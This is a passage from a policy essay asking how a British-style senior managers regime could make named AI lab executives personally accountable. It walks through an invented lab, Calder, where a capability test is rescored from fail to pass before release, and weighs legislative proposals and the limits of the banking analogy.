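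**Criminal law** follows a similar pattern. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. The same year another jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach, and he received probation. His case is relevant to anyone answering the FTC's questions about AI incidents, because his crime was hiding the breach rather than letting it happen. If a model caused deaths, prosecutors could charge an executive with manslaughter, but they would have to prove a high degree of fault and that this fault caused the deaths. The American doctrine under which executives can be convicted of food and drug offences they knew nothing about does not cover AI.

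Suppose the head of an AI lab overrules the safety team in writing, cuts a month of testing to two weeks and does not lie about it. If this breaks the lab's framework, California could fine the company up to $1 million, and the European Commission might fine it much more. If the model injures people, they could sue the company and perhaps the executive. If it injures nobody, the executive faces no legal penalty. A British regulator could fine a banker at that stage if the bank had broken a rule, because the duty of responsibility applies even if nobody is harmed. A government would need a new law to fine the head of an AI lab in the same way.

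## What would a senior managers regime for AI labs look like?

A government that wanted to copy the SMCR would start by making each AI lab tell a regulator, in advance, which executive answers for which safety decision. The regulator could then penalise an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. Most people who called for personal liability at AI labs in 2026 said much more about the punishment than about who should answer for what.

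### A map for an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Calder employs 5,000 people, sells a chatbot and a coding agent, and still has its founder as chief executive. Its responsibilities map might name six people.

| Area | Who answers | What the statement of responsibilities covers | Limit on the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Chief safety officer | Which tests run, whether they finish, every change to a result, and accurate reports to the chief executive and board | Pay does not depend on launch dates |
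| Release decision | Chief executive | Releasing, delaying or withdrawing a model, with written reasons | Cannot delegate the decision |
| Internal use of models | Chief research officer | Who may use an unreleased model, and what AI agents may do unsupervised | Needs a test report first |
| Security of model weights | Chief information security officer | Protecting the files that make up a trained model from theft | Can refuse access to anyone, including the founder |
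| Incident reporting | Chief risk officer | Telling regulators on time, and correcting earlier reports | Does not run research or products |
| Speaking-up channel | An independent director | Whether concerns get an answer in time, and whether anyone retaliates | Is not an employee |

The release decision belongs to the chief executive because nobody else at Calder has authority over both the safety team and the people who want to launch. The chief safety officer can advise against a release but can't stop it. If the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the map requires a written reply to the advice, and the board gets a copy of both. These rules are meant to prevent confusion over whether the chief safety officer agreed to a release or only heard about it.

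*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that labs publish a map of who holds each power and who can override it. It would require a named person for each consequential decision, since a committee can't be asked afterwards why it said yes. Before acting, the lab would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if labs adopt the idea.

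The SMCR makes senior managers responsible for areas of a business, while Rosenbacke and colleagues assign responsibility for individual decisions. A lab needs both, because assigning areas ensures that someone is responsible even when nobody noticed that a decision was being made, and recording decisions shows what that person knew at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that outsiders can also use a map of responsibilities to see whom to put pressure on. To limit this, Calder could publish the names and areas and give the details only to the regulator.

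One way to test a responsibilities map is to pick an awkward decision and check whether the map makes exactly one person responsible for it. Anthropic, for example, left its bioweapon filters off for contractors for 11 months. Contractors are neither customers nor staff, so no one would be responsible for a similar decision at Calder if the statement on internal use covered only employees.

British banks have a related problem with the AI they buy. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that regulators asked whether AI needed its own prescribed responsibility, and the feedback was against it, so the manager of each business area answers for the AI in that area. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard asks what should happen to a manager who approved a tool but had no responsibility for its later performance. The Mills Review still concluded that the framework needed "progressive adaptation, not wholesale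 replacement", as the software company Curvestone reports. A lab can't divide responsibility for AI by business area, because AI is the whole business. It has to divide it by the stages of a model's life, and mistakes are most likely to be missed in the handovers between stages.

Internal use is probably the hardest area to control, because so much of it is done by agents with nobody watching. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date. A lab that starts thousands of short-lived agents a day might have to register types of agent rather than each agent. Calder's chief research officer would be accountable for maintaining the register and for stopping agents that nobody owns, but not for every mistake an agent makes.

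Someone also has to check that the map matches what people do. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends an internal audit team for this kind of work but warns that senior management can capture it.

### Following one failure through the map

Under Calder's safety framework, testers give each new model 50 hacking tasks. If it completes 20% or more, Calder may not release it until engineers have added extra safeguards, which takes six weeks.

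- On 2 March the new model completes 13 tasks, or 26%, and the testers record a fail.
- On 4 March the deputy head of testing examines the 13 successes and finds that in five of them the answer had leaked into the model's instructions. The deputy counts those five as failures, which brings the score down to 16%, changes the record to a pass and tells the chief safety officer that the problem is solved.
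- On 5 March a tester complains through the speaking-up channel that nobody has examined the 37 failures.
- On 9 March the chief executive approves the release from a paper that lists the test as passed.
- On 16 March Calder releases the model.

In April an outside researcher reports that the model is better at hacking than Calder said, and Calder finally checks all 50 tasks. Six of the 37 failures came from a broken tool that would have defeated anyone. Without the 11 flawed tasks, the model completed 8 of 39:

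deputy's score: 8 ÷ 50 = 16%

corrected score: 8 ÷ (50 − 5 − 6) = 8 ÷ 39 ≈ 20.5%

The model should have failed. Nobody lied, and the deputy was right about the five leaked answers. But the deputy wanted the model to pass, and so looked for flaws only in the evidence that it should fail.

Calder broke its own framework by releasing the model without the extra safeguards, and that is already a violation in California. A regulator with SMCR powers would then ask who was responsible for the area and whether that person took reasonable steps.

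The **chief safety officer** is responsible for every change to a result. It would have been reasonable to require a written explanation whenever someone changed a fail to a pass, with approval from a person who had no stake in the launch, though not to expect an executive to check thousands of test runs. It would also have been reasonable to ask on 4 March how the problem was solved. Fixing and rerunning the 11 tasks would have taken two or three days, and the launch was 12 days away. This executive probably failed to take reasonable steps, much as Carlos Abarca did when he relied on his supplier's assurance without checking it.

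The **chief executive** is a closer case. A chief executive who saw only the word "passed", in a paper from a competent team, had little reason to doubt it. One who had also seen the fail on 2 March should have asked why the result changed within a week. If the chief executive had written to the deputy on 3 March to say that the launch date could not move, the regulator would also want to know whether that message led to the new score. Emails are better evidence here than the map, which shows only whom to ask.

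The **independent director** would have to explain why the tester's complaint got no answer for a month. A 30-day reply target is normal for a complaints process, but useless when the launch is 11 days away. A reasonable step would have been to send any concern about a pending release to the chief executive and the board within a day or two.

The **chief risk officer** did nothing wrong before April. From then on, the officer has a duty to report the breach on time and correct the safety report that Calder published with the model. Withholding the corrected score for a month would be worse than the original error, because somebody at Calder would know about the error.

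These judgements don't depend on whether criminals used the model to break into anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a review should judge the decision and not its outcome, so that the record can be used to defend a careful decision that turned out badly, but not a decision to ignore a warning without a reason.

The example also shows a weakness in copying the British duty exactly. Suppose the corrected score had been 18%. Calder would have made the same careless change to the record, but the release would have complied with the framework. Because the company had committed no breach, the duty of responsibility would not apply to anyone. Calder's framework could close this gap by requiring a second person to approve any change to a failed result. Skipping that step would then be a breach, whatever the corrected score was.

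### What people have proposed

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In the Fortune article *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) says that being legally responsible for a product people swallowed kept him awake at night, and argues that this was good for the product. He had a checklist of what to test, but being personally exposed made him worry about what was missing from it. He complains that AI executives can make billions from decisions that put the public at risk, while their companies treat any fine as "just another line item". In September, leaders of several big labs signed an accord at the White House promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary.

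Tsetis would penalise only leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Under these rules, an executive who read the tester's complaint and launched anyway would be penalised, but Calder's chief safety officer, who was careless but didn't know of the danger, probably would not be.

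His evidence is his own account of running one company, in an industry where a harmful product is easier to recognise than in AI. He says personal liability makes problems reach the top early, but it can also teach staff to hide their mistakes. Underfunding of safety would be particularly hard to prove without a standard for how much is enough. A responsibilities map would help a little, because the regulator could compare the staff and computing power that the chief safety officer asked for with what the chief executive granted.

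The economist Dean Baker would rely on criminal liability, which he calls the simplest route in an article that Resilience republished as *If the AI executives are driving drunk* (2026). He expects existing law to leave plenty of room for state prosecutions and civil suits, and gives the example of an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. He would like sensible regulation but doesn't trust the people now running federal departments to provide it.

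Drunk driving, the comparison in his title, is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, because the law sets a blood alcohol limit that the police can measure. Existing law sets no such limit for releasing an AI model, so a prosecutor would usually have to wait for a disaster and then prove that one executive's decision caused it.

Baker's distrust of regulators is also a good argument against some versions of a senior managers regime. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of the most capable models on unspecified criteria. A government that could also reject or ban executives on unspecified criteria could remove people for political reasons. Britain lets executives appeal to an independent tribunal, which cut Jes Staley's fine by over a third, and an AI regime would need the same right of appeal.

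In Congress, a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would make building "artificial superintelligence" punishable by up to 20 years in prison and halt work on advanced AI until the government had set up a watchdog (Ganglani (2026), *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). A bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Sanders bill would determine whether anyone may build a particular technology, so it would not help a regulator decide who should be held responsible for a mishandled test.

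In April 2026, British MPs voted to make senior technology executives criminally liable if their companies fail to remove intimate images shared without consent, and backed a 48-hour deadline for removal. In the same debate they voted against criminalising the developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). The chatbot proposals carried a sentence of up to five years in prison, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. MPs may have had several reasons, but it is easier to check whether a company met a 48-hour deadline than whether a chatbot is harmful.

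The trade body techUK raised a related objection when Parliament was considering wider executive liability in the Online Safety Bill. It complained that managers could be prosecuted for general non-compliance without prior escalation, even if they had done their best. The SMCR mostly avoids these problems, since supervisors normally raise concerns long before anyone opens an investigation, and an executive who took reasonable steps is not liable.

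Australia's government plans mandatory safety standards for AI labs and a new regulator to enforce them. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer, says in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) that the reforms would include a "failure to prevent" offence that could apply to a company or an individual even without intent or negligence. That would be stricter than the SMCR, under which the regulator must prove that the manager fell short.

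Two British parliamentary committees have asked for much of what a senior managers regime would need, but in the summaries of their reports the duties fall on companies, not individual executives. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a model and weak protection for whistleblowers, and suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a new regulator and for responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie compares today's labs with banks before 2008 and wants a British regulator for the most powerful models, but doesn't discuss the personal accountability that Britain introduced after the financial crisis.

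Some proposals deliberately leave executives out. Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a lab would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model causes, and could not argue in its defence that the model "acted on its own". This would help victims more than fining an executive would. But a company can't pay more than it has, so if a lab worth $300 billion caused $1.5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a fifth. An article in Lawfare therefore proposes making the labs jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay. Executives can't pay more than they have either, but a regulator can hold them accountable before anyone is harmed.

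### Does the banking model transfer?

The most obvious difference between banks and AI labs is that a bank needs a licence. A regulator can tell a bank that a candidate is unsuitable because the bank can't trade without the regulator's permission, whereas most labs need no permission. Labs' own proposals would do little to change this. The draft bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* would leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model, and only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages were at stake.

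But a government can make companies name responsible people, and can fine those people, without a licensing system. British courts can disqualify someone from being a director of any company for up to 15 years, even though most companies have no licence. A licence also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Until there is a law, they would give an outside supervisor a contractual right to halt certain actions. The lack of a licence is a serious problem for approving executives in advance, but only a minor one for the rest of the regime.

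The lack of detailed rules is a bigger difficulty. A regulator judges whether an executive took reasonable steps partly by what other competent people do, and banks have had decades to establish this. Nobody has settled how many hacking tasks make a good test, for instance. A score of 16% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Calder's model might have failed a larger test. A chief safety officer could fairly reply that every lab uses tests of that size. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposed framework for regulation, found that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors were much less developed than the rest of the framework, which depends on them.

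Still, none of the reasonable steps at Calder depended on knowing how dangerous the model was. They were to write down the reason for a change, have someone independent check it and answer a complaint before the launch. A regulator can judge all of these without a technical rulebook. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles and closely oversee how labs follow them, and some regulators might even work permanently in the labs' offices. Such supervisors would soon learn what careful labs do, but they would need records to work from. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn that labs disclose too little about their testing and governance for anyone to verify safety claims or establish liability. A duty to document safety decisions should therefore come before any duty of responsibility.

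There are also very few labs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American companies building the most advanced systems at five to ten. If ten labs each had 12 senior managers, a regulator could interview all 120 every year, whereas the PRA interviewed around 5% of its candidates. But 120 people won't generate many cases. At the PRA's rate of about six investigations a year for 7,850 roles, the AI regulator would open one every 11 years:

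7,850 ÷ (6 × 120) ≈ 10.9

Cases would be too rare for executives to learn from them what "reasonable steps" means, so the regulator would have to publish guidance with worked examples and explain its reasons when it cleared someone.

A founder may control the lab's board, which removes a check that the British regime relies on. Barclays' board could cut Staley's bonus by £500,000, but Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, and a board can't easily discipline someone who can replace it. The map would also be less useful, since a concern taken to the board would go to the founder's appointees. A regulator is then the only body that can penalise the founder, so outside accountability is more necessary. The independent director in charge of Calder's speaking-up channel should therefore be able to go straight to the regulator, and the founder should not be able to remove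 that director without telling the regulator why.

A lab could also respond to an order to stop by moving the work to another jurisdiction, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, and most developers of advanced models are already outside British jurisdiction. A country can set conditions on sales to its customers wherever the lab is based, as the EU does, but it is harder to hold executives personally accountable from abroad. A British regulator could require Calder to name someone in London, but that person might run a sales office and have no say over a release decided in San Francisco. Fining them would be unjust and would have little effect on the people who made the decision. Foreign banks' British branches also have local senior managers, but those managers control much of what the branch does. A senior managers regime for labs would work best in the country where the executives live, which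 for most Western labs is the United States.

Finally, the safety chief could become the scapegoat. Calder's chief safety officer is more likely to be liable than the chief executive, who had the final say, and the British formula for fines would make this worse. The PRA based Abarca's fine on 15% of his yearly income from the bank. Suppose Calder pays its chief safety officer $4 million a year, while the founder takes a salary of $100,000 and already owns shares worth $5 billion. Before any adjustments, the formula gives

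chief safety officer: 0.15 × $4,000,000 = $600,000

founder: 0.15 × $100,000 = $15,000

A regulator can increase a fine to deter others, but it would do better to base the fine from the start on a measure that includes the executive's shares. The statements of responsibilities also need to match real authority, so that a safety chief who advises against a release in writing has a complete defence if the chief executive overrules the advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the purpose of naming people is to stop decisions disappearing into committees, not to make one person responsible for an institution's failure. They accept that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend. At Calder, the safety chief might start to oppose every release, and the chief executive would then learn to ignore the advice.

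### Lighter and heavier versions

A government could adopt any of these elements without the ones below it.

| Element | What it would mean at Calder | What the banking evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Named people and a map | The regulator knows whom to call | The best-supported part: most PRA supervisors found the SMCR useful for holding people to account |
| Signed statement before release | The chief executive confirms that tests are complete and lists every changed result | Mixed: TSB's board relied on Abarca's statement, which was wrong |
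| Fines under a reasonable steps test | The chief safety officer pays for the unchecked score | Regulators can win, but cases are slow and Abarca's fine was small |
| Deferred pay | Calder cancels shares that executives have not yet received | Banks cut pay more readily than they record misconduct, but the rules predate the SMCR |
| Bans | A banned executive cannot move to another lab | A tribunal upheld Staley's ban, almost six years after the misleading letter |
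| Approval before appointment | The regulator vets each new executive | Weak: the PRA had formally rejected nobody by late 2020, and Britain is easing the requirement |
| Prison for reckless decisions | Prosecutors charge the chief executive | Untested: there is no public record of a prosecution |

None of this evidence shows that personal accountability made banks fail less often. It supports the lighter elements mainly because they impose little burden and help a regulator do its ordinary work. A release statement would be most useful if it had to include particular facts. A signature under "the model is safe" would add little, but Calder's chief executive could not have completed a list of changed results without learning about the one on 4 March.

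Deferred pay looks more promising at labs than at banks, because labs already pay senior staff largely in shares that they receive over several years. It would have little effect on a founder who already owns the shares, so a regime that relied on it would fail to discipline the most powerful person at the lab. A ban is probably the only penalty on the list that matters to founders, but it is also the most open to political abuse. I would introduce it only with a clear legal test and a right of appeal.

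Criminal penalties make the most sense for deception, such as destroying test records or lying to the regulator. A prosecutor can prove that an executive lied without showing how dangerous the model was. Prosecuting bad judgement would be much harder and more likely to discourage people from writing down their doubts.

The lighter elements could also fit into regulatory schemes already under discussion. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting labs opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Those bodies could make a responsibilities map a condition of certification. Ball also argues for regulating companies instead of models, because labs update their models almost weekly. Holding named executives accountable has the same advantage,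 since a chief safety officer remains responsible when the models change.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA registers individual brokers and can bar them from the industry, so a close copy would be able to hold individuals as well as companies to account. Labs would probably accept registration more readily than bans.
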